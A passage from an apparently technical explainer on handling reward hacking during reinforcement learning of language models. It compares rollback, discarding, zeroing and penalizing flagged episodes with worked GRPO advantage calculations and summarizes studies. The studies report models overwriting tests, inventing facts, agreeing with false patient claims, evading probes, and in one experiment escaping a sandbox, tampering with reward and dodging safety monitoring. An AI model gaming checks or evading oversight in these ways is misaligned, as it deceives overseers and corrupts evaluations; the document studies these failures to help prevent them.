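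Even the earliest date may be too late, because a model can try to hack long before it succeeds. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems in a setting where they could rewrite the tests. At first the models often did this, but their own solutions could not pass the new tests. These attempts earned little reward, and the models turned to solving the problems. Later they went back to hacking and replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and successful hacks dominated the rest of training.

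A team that looked only at successful hacks would conclude that the hacking began in that last phase, and might roll back to a checkpoint from the middle phase, when the models seemed to be working honestly. To test a checkpoint before choosing it, the team could run it many times on the unrepaired environment and count attempts at the hack, including failed ones. It could compare that count with those for an earlier checkpoint and the model from before reinforcement learning. If even the starting model attempts the hack, rolling back further won't remove the tendency.

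The team also has to track down any data that the discarded model produced. If some of its answers are in a fine-tuning dataset, they will still be there after the team restores the old weights, and training on them later could teach the model to hack rewards again.

The most drastic option is to repeat reinforcement learning from the beginning. OpenAI appears to be doing something close to this with GPT-6. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company canceled the release after tests found more deception than in earlier models, but plans to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behavior. The reported problems were deception and acting without permission, which have not been confirmed as reward hacking.

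Starting over also lets a team change the model that enters reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that when Xiaomi's team saw a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments, it made training examples from those cases and added them to mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning. This is sensible if the model had the tendency from the start.

### What unaddressed hacking can cause

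How much effort a team should put into removing a hack depends on what else the model learns from it. A model that has learned only to search one repository's history is a smaller problem than one that has learned to put its score above everything else. Anthropic tested how extensive the damage can be by deliberately training a large, Opus-class model on 80 of its own flawed environments. Monitoring had caught a model hacking some of these environments in a real training run, and a quality review had found that the others could be hacked.

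Anthropic then placed the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the summer's cybersecurity incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to the company and third parties. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. On one task it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on a version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

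The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that training on these environments caused the change. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the cheating, because the model also received more reinforcement learning. Training another copy on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would have separated the two effects. Anthropic also picked the environments because they were hackable, so the result doesn't show how much damage a few flawed environments would do in a normal training mix. Another language model simulated the result of every action, so the model might behave differently with real systems.

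Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of alignment problems, or even of its own incidents. In August it suspected that flawed environments had contributed to the incidents. It later examined one of the faults behind them, the models' tendency to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. Training transcripts contained examples of this, but their rate did not increase over training, and Anthropic found no definitive root cause. These findings count against the idea that rewarded cheating caused everything that went wrong.

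The same assessment complicates the favorable comparison with public models. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's production models therefore still had serious problems after it tried to remove flawed environments, even if that work prevented worse problems.

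OpenAI's technical report adds evidence from training runs not designed to produce misbehavior. The company reviewed the chains of thought from runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw that let it write files into the environment holding the library, accessed the original and copied it, and received a positive reward. In one of the runs, the models also probed their surroundings for unintended tools more often as training continued.

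This was not a controlled experiment, and OpenAI also attributes the incident to impossible tasks, the models' persistence and messages between agents. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It discovered the library hack and others only while investigating the incident, too late for a rollback to prevent what had happened.

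## What discarding, zeroing and penalizing do to a training update

Whether a team continues a run or returns to an earlier checkpoint, later updates will probably contain more hacks, and the monitor will miss some. How the team handles the flagged episodes partly determines what the model learns. GRPO compares each episode only with the others in its group, so a small example can show the effect.

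### One group of eight episodes

Suppose the model tries to fix the date parser eight times. Two attempts fix it honestly, three fail without cheating, and three copy the leaked fix. The monitor flags two of the copies and misses the third. Every attempt that passes earns a reward of 1, including the copies, and every failure earns 0. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average for the group.

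If the team does nothing, five of the eight attempts earn 1 and the average is 0.625. Discarding removes the two flagged hacks and leaves six attempts, three of which earn 1. Zeroing keeps all eight in the group, but only three still earn 1. Penalizing lowers each flagged hack's reward to −1 in this example, so the average is 0.125. For repair, the table assumes that the team has deleted the leaked fix and that the three attempts that copied it now look for it and fail.

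| Response | Group average | Honest passes (2) | Missed hack (1) | Flagged hacks (2) | Honest failures (3) | Sum over the three hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | +0.375 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 | +1.125 |
| Discard and recompute the average | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | none | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Zero | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Penalize to −1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | +0.875 | −1.125 | −0.125 | −1.375 |
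| Repair | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

Only repair separates the missed hack from the honest passes. In every other row they have the same reward, so they get the same advantage. Acting on the flagged hacks also raises the missed hack's advantage, from +0.375 with no response to +0.875 with the penalty, because lowering the flagged rewards lowers the average that each reward is compared with. The honest passes gain just as much, which the team wants, but it can't give them that gain without also giving it to the missed hack.

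A monitor that produces a score can partly separate the missed hack from the honest passes. Wong and colleagues tested a "progressive" penalty, which grows in proportion to the monitor's score. Suppose the monitor gives the flagged hacks 0.9, the missed hack 0.4 and every honest attempt 0.1, and the team subtracts the score from the reward. The honest passes then get an advantage of about +0.61 and the missed hack about +0.31. However, any change that lowers the score now raises the reward, even if the episode was never close to the threshold. In their experiments, interventions that gave the model more information about the monitor suppressed hacking better but carried a greater risk of evasion.

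Discarding a flagged hack never lowers its probability. The flagged hacks get no advantage value while the honest failures get −0.5, so the update favors flagged hacks over honest failures. Zeroing gives both the same advantage, and only the penalty gives a flagged hack a lower advantage than an honest failure.

The penalty also removes most of the training signal against ordinary failures. Each failure has an advantage of −0.625 with no response to the hacks, but only −0.125 with the penalty. If the team lowered the flagged rewards below −1.5, the group average would be negative and training would start to reinforce the failures. A pass would still have an advantage 1 higher than a failure's, but both would be positive.

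The sum in the table's last column roughly measures whether the update favors hacking overall. It treats the three hacks as one behavior, which is reasonable if they differ only slightly. The sum is negative when the hacks earn less on average than the whole group. After zeroing, the hacks' average reward is the share that the monitor missed, which here is one-third. The group average is 0.375, so zeroing discourages hacking, but only slightly. On a harder task with fewer honest passes, zeroing with the same monitor would favor hacking. Discarding can't make the sum negative, because the only hacks left are those that passed unnoticed.

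If the flagged and missed hacks differ in a way the model can learn, zeroing and penalizing make the flagged kind less likely and the missed kind more likely. A single sum over both kinds hides these opposite changes.

The comparison changes if the monitor also wrongly flags one of the two honest passes. Discarding gives that pass no advantage, so the model loses a good example but doesn't learn to avoid it. Zeroing gives it an advantage of −0.25 and the penalty gives it −0.875, so both discourage a correct repair. Under the penalty, the wrong flag also puts a third episode at −1, which lowers the group average to −0.125. Each of the three honest failures then gets +0.125, so training reinforces three incorrect repairs.

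Papers differ on what counts as zeroing and what counts as penalizing. In Wong and colleagues' coding tasks, passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned another 0.5. Their standard penalty subtracted 3 points, so a flagged hack scored the same as a failed attempt whose code compiled, which is equivalent to zeroing the hack. Doubling the penalty put the hack as far below that failed attempt as a pass is above it, as in the −1 row of the table.

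If the monitor flags an honest failure, zeroing leaves its reward at 0, but subtracting a fixed amount drops it below the rewards of other failures. A team can avoid this by checking only the attempts that passed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement. A model judge examined submissions that had passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received zero reward.

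### When no attempt passes honestly

Suppose a harder task produces three flagged hacks and five honest failures. If the hacks keep their rewards, each hack gets an advantage of +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375. Zeroing the hacks makes all eight rewards 0, and discarding them leaves five failures with identical rewards. Either way, every remaining advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the task, including how to hack.

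Penalizing the hacks with a reward of −1 lowers the average reward to −0.375. The hacks then get an advantage of −0.625, and the honest failures get +0.375 because their reward of 0 is above the average. An honest pass had the same advantage in the group of eight before any response to the hacking, even though none of these attempts fixed the parser.

That update teaches the model to prefer an honest attempt to a hack, which may help on tasks where it would otherwise cheat. But it also reinforces the mistakes in the five failed attempts, including giving up early, if any of them did. If many tasks are too hard for the model, penalizing hacks could mean that much of its positive feedback goes to failed attempts.

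Both zeroing and discarding depend on the monitor catching every hack in such a group. If it misses one of the three, zeroing gives the missed hack an advantage of +0.875 and every other attempt −0.125. The three hacks' advantages then sum to +0.625, so the update favors hacking even though the monitor caught two of the three. Discarding gives the missed hack +0.83. Penalizing the two flagged hacks with a reward of −1 brings the sum to −0.625, but the missed hack gets +1.125, more than under zeroing or discarding.

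### Dividing by the standard deviation

Some versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This changes how much each group contributes to the update and what a penalty does, but it can't distinguish a missed hack from an honest pass.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, the effect has an exact form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, consider a group of G attempts, k of which earn 1. They prove that the update is

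g = σ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here σ is the standard deviation, s̄₊ is the average direction in which to change the model to make the rewarded attempts more likely, and s̄₋ is the same average for the unrewarded attempts. Without the division by σ, σ² replaces σ.

In this formula, discarding, zeroing and repair all sort the attempts into a rewarded set and an unrewarded set. In the group of eight, σ is about 0.48 with no response or zeroing, 0.50 with discarding and 0.43 with repair, so the size of the update hardly changes. The difference is in which attempts each set contains. Zeroing moves the two flagged hacks to the unrewarded set and leaves the missed one among the honest passes, while repair moves all three.

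*What Broke & Why* (2026) objects to the extra weight that dividing gives to lopsided groups, because the model can learn more from evenly split ones. Without division, Bay and Yearick's formula gives a group of eight with a single pass an update 44 percent as large as an evenly split group's. With division, the update is 66 percent as large.

A penalty creates a third reward level, so the formula no longer applies, but the advantages are still easy to calculate. Without division by the standard deviation, each honest pass in the group of eight gets more credit from the −1 penalty (+0.875) than from zeroing (+0.625). Division reverses the order because the penalty raises the standard deviation from 0.48 to 0.78. An honest pass then gets +1.12 from the penalty, compared with +1.29 from zeroing and +1.73 from repair.

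Raising the penalty makes this worse. If the flagged hacks earned −5, dividing by the standard deviation would give an honest pass +0.77 and an honest failure +0.36. As the penalty grows further, both approach +0.58, so the update reinforces failed repairs almost as strongly as correct ones. The value for the flagged hacks can never fall below −1.73. A team that divides by the standard deviation therefore gets little extra deterrence from a very large penalty and loses much of the training signal about the task.

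In the group with no honest passes, the size of the penalty doesn't matter if advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. Each honest failure gets +0.77 whether the three flagged hacks earn −1 or −0.1. Without the division, a reward of −0.1 would give each failure only about +0.04. A team may choose a small penalty to be cautious, but the division would scale it back up in the groups where it does the most to reinforce failure.

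### Masking an episode and recomputing the group

"Discarding" can mean two different calculations. Both mask the episode, which sets its own contribution to the update to zero, but they differ in whether its reward still counts toward the group average. The table above excludes the rewards of the two flagged hacks and uses the average of the other six attempts. If the team masks the flagged hacks but keeps their rewards in the average, the average stays at 0.625. The honest passes and the missed hack then get +0.375, and the failures get −0.625.

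*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on a different problem. The developers trained a model on reasoning tasks with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt. An attempt cut off at the limit earned 0, even if it was heading toward a correct answer. The developers tried masking these attempts, with and without recomputing the average, to avoid punishing them unfairly.

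When the developers recomputed it, accuracy rose among the attempts that finished, but a growing share of attempts ran over the limit and overall accuracy in training fell. They thought this looked like a form of reward hacking. Masking without recomputing gave results between these and those of ordinary training. With a longer limit of about 32,000 tokens, all three models were equally accurate, so the developers decided not to mask.

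Attempts that ran over the length limit became more common even though all of them were detected and discarded. Wrong answers counted against the model, but running over did not. Running out of space isn't cheating, but hacks could likewise become more common if they are only discarded, even with a perfect detector.

Leaving the masked episodes in the average would probably affect hacks differently than it affected truncated attempts, because truncated attempts earn 0 and lower the average, while flagged hacks earn 1 and raise it. In the group of eight, the six remaining advantages then add up to −0.75, so training lowers the probability of the failures by more than it raises the probability of the passes. The lost probability has to go to other behavior, which could include the flagged hacks. Recomputing the average without them avoids this because the remaining advantages add up to zero.

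A team could also set the flagged rewards to 0, recompute the advantages, and then mask the flagged episodes while leaving the other advantages unchanged. Those remaining advantages would add up to +0.75, which should draw some probability away from the flagged hacks without penalizing them directly. The missed hack would get an advantage of +0.625, the same as with zeroing alone.

When Wong and colleagues discard a flagged episode, they recompute the average, but the episode still has a small influence on training because they keep its contribution to the KL term. This separate part of the training objective discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model. It might pull a hack that has become common back toward its original probability, though its weight was only 0.001. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyze data, removes invalid episodes from both the reward-based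 update and the KL term. Its invalid episodes are attempts that never submitted an answer or never made a successful tool call, rather than hacks.

Discarding also makes groups smaller, so more of them have identical rewards and the model learns nothing from them. If each honest attempt has a 25 percent chance of passing, Bay and Yearick's formula puts the probability that all rewards in a group are identical at about 10 percent with eight attempts and 18 percent with six. Wong and colleagues note that heavy discarding can sharply increase the number of groups without a signal, which effectively reduces the data in each update.

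Recomputing the average raises a further problem with coding agents, because one episode can become several training examples. The training software splits an episode when the agent summarizes its history and continues from the summary, or hands part of the job to a subagent. In the coding runs reported in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each episode produced 2.4 examples on average.

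The paper by He and colleagues describes two attempts at one task. One passes and produces three examples, while the other fails and produces one. The average reward is 0.5 over episodes but 0.75 over examples. They argue for averaging over episodes, since how the software divides an attempt into examples shouldn't affect its advantage. That is sensible in principle, but the change didn't help by itself. Validation reward was 35.0 percent when they averaged over examples and 33.1 percent when they averaged over episodes. It reached 38.2 percent only when they also gave each episode equal weight in the loss.

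The same splitting can make a monitor's flag ineffective. If the subagent finds the leaked fix, the main agent pastes it in, and the team discards only the subagent's examples, the rest of the hack still gets its full reward.

### Acting on part of an episode

The responses to hacking described so far treat a whole episode as good or bad. Xiaomi's training system for MiMo-V2.6 can also act on parts of an episode. It organizes the data in four levels. A sample is a task and the group of attempts at it, and a sequence is one attempt. Each sequence contains one or more contexts, which are separate conversations such as the main agent's and a subagent's. Each context consists of segments, which are single turns.

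A penalty module applies rules to this data. A rule can be hand-written or use a model as a judge, and it can examine a segment, a context or a sequence. The developers choose what happens when a rule flags something.

| Action | Effect on training | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Leaves the flagged content out of the loss | The flagged turn, conversation or attempt |
| Advantage shaping | Sets the advantage to a chosen value, scales it or subtracts from it | The tokens in the flagged content |
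| Monitor | None; the system only records the event | The flagged turn, conversation or attempt |
| Early stop | Ends the attempt immediately and sets its outcome reward to 0 | The whole attempt, with separate actions for the turn that triggered the rule and for earlier turns; other conversations in the attempt are masked |

If masking removes every model-written turn in a conversation, the system drops the conversation. An attempt with no surviving conversations gets an advantage of zero, and the system rejects a task with no surviving attempts. The module's rules can catch garbled text, repetition, calls to tools that don't exist, and infrastructure failures the model didn't cause.

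Masking suits an infrastructure failure because the attempt gives no useful evidence about the model. Monitoring alone is useful for testing a new rule, since the team can see how often the rule fires before letting it affect training. Early stopping saves the computing time that the rest of a bad attempt would have used, but the team can't find out whether the attempt would have recovered. If the rule often flags honest work, early stopping could lose many useful attempts.

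The training penalties described in *MiMo-V2.6* apply to badly formatted output and faulty tool calls. If an attempt with such an error has a positive advantage, the system masks the flagged tokens so that success doesn't reinforce the error. If the advantage is negative, the system multiplies the penalty on those tokens by a factor greater than 1. It then adjusts the other tokens' advantages to keep the total positive and total negative advantage roughly constant. For example, if masked tokens held a tenth of a batch's positive advantage, the system would raise the rest by one-ninth.

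The developers make this adjustment because too much negative advantage can make the model's choices increasingly random. A negative advantage discourages what the model wrote without specifying what it should write instead. Penalizing whole episodes raises the same concern. In the group of eight, the negative advantages total −1.875 with zeroing and −2.625 with the −1 penalty.

Acting on single turns could also help with a habit that persists after the environment is repaired, such as searching for the deleted fix before fixing the parser honestly. Masking the search would keep the update from reinforcing it while still crediting the work on the parser. This works less well when the search succeeds, because the later turns that paste in the copied code are also part of the hack.

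Xiaomi's team zeroed the reward for confirmed hacks. On most of its coding tasks, when a group of attempts contained both passes and failures, a model grader compared them all. If the grader found evidence that an attempt depended on a leaked or external answer, the system set that attempt's reward to 0 and recomputed the group average. The grader also ranked the remaining passes by code quality, and the system shifted positive advantage from the weaker passes to the stronger ones.

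This ranking could help or hurt if the grader misses a hack. A clumsy workaround would probably rank low and lose some of its advantage, but a copy of the project's official fix may well be the best code in the group. Suppose that, after zeroing, the grader gives the missed hack full marks and each honest repair half marks. Under Xiaomi's formula, before any cap on the adjustment, the hack's advantage would rise from +0.625 to about +0.94, and the honest repairs would fall to about +0.47 each.

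## Experiments that compare discarding with penalties

Calculating a single update shows which attempts training reinforces, but the policy changes after each of the hundreds of updates in a run. To find out how a run ends, researchers have to train the same model repeatedly with different responses to hacking. Wong and colleagues ran the largest such comparison discussed here. In their coding runs, weak penalties didn't stop the hacking, the strongest penalties often made the model give up on the task, and discarding episodes labeled as hacks sometimes failed even when all the labels were correct.

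### Three tasks that a small model learns to cheat on

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks per step. The model answered without writing out any reasoning first, so the monitors could use only its answers or its activations. The researchers ran every experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

In the coding environment, the model could redefine the function that ran the tests. The problems came from LeetCode, and the model solved about 20 percent of them before training. Runs in this environment lasted 400 steps.

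In the medical environment, the model also trained for 400 steps, answering patients' questions. The researchers added a leading question to each patient's question, and half of the leading questions suggested something false, such as that smoking strengthens the gums. An answer that matched a physician's earned 1 point. The hack was to agree with the patient, which still earned 0.5 points when the answer was wrong.

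In the biography environment, the model was trained for 200 steps to write a paragraph about a famous person, with rewards for the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the writing. Doubling the weight on the number of facts was enough to create a hack. Without a monitor, the model learned to pad its paragraphs with invented details, and the share of claims that a verifier could support fell from 23 to 11 percent.

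The researchers built the main probe for each environment from unrelated examples of similar misbehavior, such as deception for coding. They gave the main judge, Qwen3 235B, a description of the grading that left out the loophole. Both monitors therefore resemble those of a team that expects hacking but doesn't yet know what form it will take.

A coding run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct solutions during training. It also counted as hacked if correct solutions fell below half their original rate, because some models learned to submit useless answers that the monitor didn't flag. After training, the researchers closed the loophole and measured how many problems the model could solve.

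### When a fixed penalty makes hacking unprofitable

The standard penalty in the coding environment canceled the 3 points for passing the tests. With either the probe or the judge, most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained against the judge finished slightly better at coding than the original model, and models trained against the probe finished slightly worse. Both did worse than models trained without the loophole.

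One likely reason is that hacking still paid better than honest work. Let *s* be the share of honest attempts that pass, *r* the monitor's recall, *f* its false positive rate and *w* the penalty as a multiple of the 3 points. Leaving out the half point that either kind of attempt earns if its code compiles, a hack earns 3(1 − wr) on average and an honest attempt earns 3(s − wf). Honest work pays better when

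w(r − f) > 1 − s

Wong and colleagues consider a case in which the monitor is right 90 percent of the time and the model solves about 35 percent of the problems. Including the half point, a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt earns about 1.25.

At that solve rate, w(r − f) must exceed 0.65. The table applies this condition to several monitors. The researchers measured the figures for the probe and the judge on held-out coding problems.

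| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the reward for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 5.3 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 1.57 |
| Probe, sensitive threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 1.35 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.02 |
| Simulated monitor, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Perfect monitor | 100% | 0% | 0.65 |

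The researchers had set the probe's thresholds using the deception examples, and those thresholds didn't carry over well to code. A threshold meant to flag 10 percent of honest responses flagged almost 40 percent.

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for passing. At 0.5, hacking earns a net reward even if the monitor catches every hack. At the strict threshold, the penalty would have to be more than five times the reward to cancel the expected gain from hacking. In practice, light penalties and strict thresholds didn't reduce hacking at all. The models learned to hack in spite of the occasional penalty, without first learning to evade the monitor.

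An average over all tasks also obscures results on the hardest ones. On tasks that the model never solves, a penalty equal to the reward fails to discourage hacking if the monitor misses any hacks. This seems to have happened in one of the researchers' preliminary runs, which used a simulated monitor with 90 percent accuracy. Hacks earned 0.8 points on average and failed attempts earned 0.5, and the model was hacking heavily by the end.

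Hacking was less common when the average penalty was larger relative to the rest of the reward (a correlation of −0.65). But the researchers measured this ratio over the first 20 steps, before hacking had emerged, so nearly all of those penalties must have gone to honest attempts. The setups that deterred hacking best therefore also tended to penalize honest work most heavily at the start.

The break-even condition treats recall as fixed, although a model can learn to produce hacks that the monitor misses. Simulated monitors with random errors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, probably because random errors give the model no pattern to exploit. The condition also assumes that the model has already found the hack. In one run with the sensitive threshold, the probe flagged about 60 percent of responses at the start, none of which were hacks, and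 the model never learned to hack.

### Penalties that grow with the monitor's score

When Wong and colleagues pooled their probe and judge runs, proportional penalties produced the fewest hacked or degenerate runs, followed by fixed penalties and then discarding.

The strongest version, a proportional penalty at twice the reward for passing, caused 40 percent of runs to degenerate, meaning that the model stopped trying to solve the problems. Some models returned a function's input unchanged, printed "Hello, world!" or filled the answer with blank lines. Degeneration was otherwise rare, with 12 cases in the paper's 670 training runs.

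At this weight, the model can earn more reward by giving up than by making an honest attempt. The penalty is 6 points times the monitor's score, so if the monitor gives honest attempts a score of 0.3, each loses 1.8 points. If all of them compile and 20 percent pass, their average reward is 0.5 for compiling plus 0.6 for passing minus the 1.8 penalty, or −0.7. One of the useless programs that the researchers recorded scored only 0.03, so it would lose 0.18 points and end with +0.32. A correct solution would still earn more than that, but on problems the model rarely solves, the useless program would earn more than an honest attempt does on average.

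A fixed penalty creates less of this incentive because it doesn't penalize honest attempts that aren't flagged. Lowering the weight of a proportional penalty also helps, but it weakens the deterrent.

### Discarding with perfect and imperfect labels

Discarding had one clear advantage when the monitor was a probe. Unlike penalties, it did not teach models to change their internal activations in ways that lowered the probe's score. Some models still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. When the monitor was a judge, discarding brought no benefit.

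Imperfect monitors can't fully explain why discarding fails, because it also failed with perfect labels. In one experiment, Wong and colleagues removed every episode that met their definition of a hack, so no successful hack contributed to the reward-based update, yet hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

The cause was that the labels didn't cover every episode in which the model replaced the tests. The researchers counted an episode as a hack only if the model replaced the tests and its wrong solution passed the new ones. If the model replaced the tests but also solved the problem, the episode stayed in training with full reward. Failed hacks, in which the solution didn't pass even the model's own tests, also stayed in training. In the run that the paper illustrates, these two kinds came to make up most of the episodes left after discarding.

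Discarding can actively reinforce the habit of replacing the tests, even if the habit does nothing to help the model solve problems. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, eight replace the tests and eight don't, and two solutions in each half are correct. Of the six wrong solutions that come with replaced tests, five pass the replacement and one fails. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the three responses have these effects:

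| Response to the five hacks | Sum of advantages, tests replaced | Sum of advantages, tests left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Discard and recompute the average | +0.91 | −0.91 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Penalize to −1 | −2.5 | +2.5 |

After discarding, two of the three remaining attempts that replaced the tests pass, compared with two of the eight that left the tests alone. Replacing the tests is now associated with passing, because discarding removed most of the wrong solutions from the first group but none of the six from the second. Training therefore makes replacing the tests more likely, which produces more hacks to discard.

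Zeroing avoids this bias by keeping the five wrong solutions in the group as failures. In this example, repairing the environment so that replacement tests have no effect would give the same result without needing labels. Only the penalty discourages replacing the tests, and it does so even though two correct solutions with replaced tests still get a positive advantage.

Wong and colleagues' simpler explanation is that without a penalty, the model never learns that the hack is bad. That is true, but it doesn't explain why hacking would increase. The bias in the example could explain the increase, although the paper doesn't test for it directly.

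A team that discards episodes should therefore remove attempts at the hack as well as successes. For a leaked fix, the team could discard any episode in which the agent searched for the fix, even if it then solved the task itself. This would also remove some honest solutions, and the Qwen team's audit suggests that those may be common.

### Better monitors in the medical and biography tasks

The researchers then used what they learned in the coding environment to design interventions for the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some hard tasks with easier ones. They switched from penalties to discarding episodes with probes, but kept the penalties and used a more capable model with judges.

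In the medical experiments, the first probe had not reduced hacking, but the improved version cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with runs that had no monitor. The improved judge cut it by 23.2 points. Both brought hacking down to the level of models trained without the loophole. Performance was 1.2 points lower with the probe and unaffected by the judge.

In tests on held-out questions, lowering the medical probe's threshold raised its recall from 18 to 75 percent and its false positive rate from 10 to 48 percent. If it made errors at that rate during training, the researchers were discarding almost half of the honest answers, and the model still learned nearly as much. A penalty would have lowered the reward for those answers. Discarding can work even with a very inaccurate monitor when honest examples are plentiful.

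In the biography environment, the improved judge eliminated hacking, a drop of 86.2 points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9 points. The judge was also a much better monitor for this task, so these figures don't show that penalties beat discarding. The judge's success depended on both a lower threshold and a more capable model.

The researchers used the same probe to compare discarding episodes with penalizing hacks, and changed one design choice at a time. With the same model and training method, discarding did better than penalizing in the medical environment and slightly worse in the biography environment, so neither response is better across all tasks.

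Repairing the reward led to more accurate biographies than penalizing hacks did. When models were trained with the original reward weights, which removed the loophole, the verifier could support 49 percent of the claims in their biographies. With the loophole in place and the best judge applying penalties, the figure was 32 percent, although the penalties had stopped the large-scale invention of facts. This repair only required changing a single number, which is much easier than most repairs.

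The researchers used labeled examples from each environment to set the final thresholds. A team could do the same for a hack it had already found, but not for unknown hacks. Wong and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from the false positive rate in the first 15 to 20 steps, before hacking emerges.

### Why the earlier benchmark favored penalties

Wong and colleagues had published preliminary results from an early version of the coding environment in December 2025. Those results favored penalties. With a perfect monitor, penalties held hacking at about 0 percent, while discarding left it at 0.9 percent. Models trained with either method also became better at coding than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

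The gap was wider with imperfect monitors. With a probe as the monitor, penalties prevented hacking in all three runs, while discarding failed in one of three. With a judge, discarding failed in two of three runs. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four runs with discarding and in one with penalties. But discarding harmed learning less, leaving models about 2.3 points better at coding at the same monitor accuracy.

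In one of the failed runs, the monitor flagged more than half of all episodes. Discarding them left a small batch in which correct solutions were rare, so the few hacks the monitor missed had a large effect on each update. In these conditions, hacking can become common within a few steps, even if the monitor is still fairly accurate.

The November 2026 paper instead recommends discarding when the monitor is a probe. Several changes to the experiments help to explain the difference.

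The researchers had trained the earlier probe on examples of the hacks and told the earlier judge to look for overwriting of the evaluation function. They built the later monitors without such information. When they returned to a probe trained on examples of the hack, penalties again suppressed hacking. Penalties therefore seem to work best when the team already knows what the hack looks like.

The later runs were also longer, at 400 steps instead of 200, and there were ten per setup instead of three. In the earlier runs with perfect labels, attempts to replace the tests were still increasing when training ended. The outbreaks in four of the ten longer runs may be a continuation of that trend. Three runs are also too few to estimate well how often a response fails, because most runs have either no hacking or a lot of it.

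The later paper also tests whether training against a probe has changed the activations that the probe reads, which the benchmark did not measure. A penalty can produce a model that never hacks but whose probe no longer works, so discarding looks better by this measure.

The researchers' overall claims have become more modest. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version with two environments, reported that the best methods matched training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. In the abstract of a later version, Wong and colleagues reported reducing hacking in the medical and biography environments from 70–100 percent to 0. The November paper reports that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, but that none fully prevented it without affecting performance.

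A team that has just confirmed a hack can train its monitor on real examples of that hack, though not of hacks it hasn't found. In some ways, this makes its situation closer to the one in the 2025 benchmark than to the one in the later paper.

### Filtering before reinforcement learning

Developers can also remove hacks from the examples that a model imitates before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared this with penalties, using a number puzzle. The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, for example 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach 57. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file containing the test. A hack is an answer that passes the test without solving the original puzzle, so the researchers can identify every hack exactly.

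They first collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This is a common way to filter training data, but it keeps successful hacks as well as correct answers. About 1.2 percent of the solutions they kept were hacks, which o4-mini had produced without being prompted to cheat.

That small share had a large effect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to hack when it was trained with reinforcement learning alone. When it first imitated the o4-mini examples, it hacked almost never at the start of reinforcement learning but in more than 96 percent of test attempts by the end.

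Khalifa and colleagues then tried several ways to prevent this in the same model. In one, they removed every hack from the examples and ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model learned to solve about 78 percent of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried.

Penalties during reinforcement learning also reduced hacking. The researchers subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from a hack's usual reward of 1. All three penalties brought hacking below 20 percent, larger ones reduced it more, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. Instructions not to tamper with the test suppressed hacking faster but harmed puzzle solving far more. The share of puzzles solved fell to zero with a strict warning and settled near 40 percent with a milder one.

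These penalties worked even though the largest still left a hack with more reward than an honest failure. The break-even condition may explain why. With perfect detection, honest work earns more reward on average when the penalty is larger than the share of honest attempts that fail. A model that solves 78 percent of the puzzles fails 22 percent of the time, so even a penalty of 0.25 is just large enough. A penalty that works on easy tasks may be too small for hard ones. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, honest attempts failed about two-thirds of the time, and a penalty of half the reward was too small.

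Filtering's success doesn't show that discarding would work as well during reinforcement learning. A model that learns by imitation can't copy a hack that isn't in its examples, but in reinforcement learning the policy produces its own episodes, so discarding one hack doesn't stop it from producing another. Filtering also addresses only one source of hacking, since two of the eight models Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone.

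The methods also need different information. To filter the examples, the researchers had to know which answers were correct, but they only had to check a fixed set once. Penalizing hacks requires checking for them throughout training, though in this environment a simple check for changes to the test or to the puzzle's numbers is enough. Most real hacks are harder to detect, and an imperfect monitor would require larger penalties.

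### Whether the effects carry over to other tasks

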